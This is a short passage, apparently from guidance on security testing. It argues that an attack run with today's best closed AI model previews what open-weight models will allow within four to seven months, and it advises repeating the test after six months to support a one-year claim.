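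A tester can partly anticipate what outside attackers will be able to do. Open-weight models have recently matched the best closed models after about four to seven months, so an attack with today's best closed model gives a preview of what anyone may be able to run by the middle of next year. This test can't cover the second half of a one-year claim, so the company should plan to repeat it after six months.
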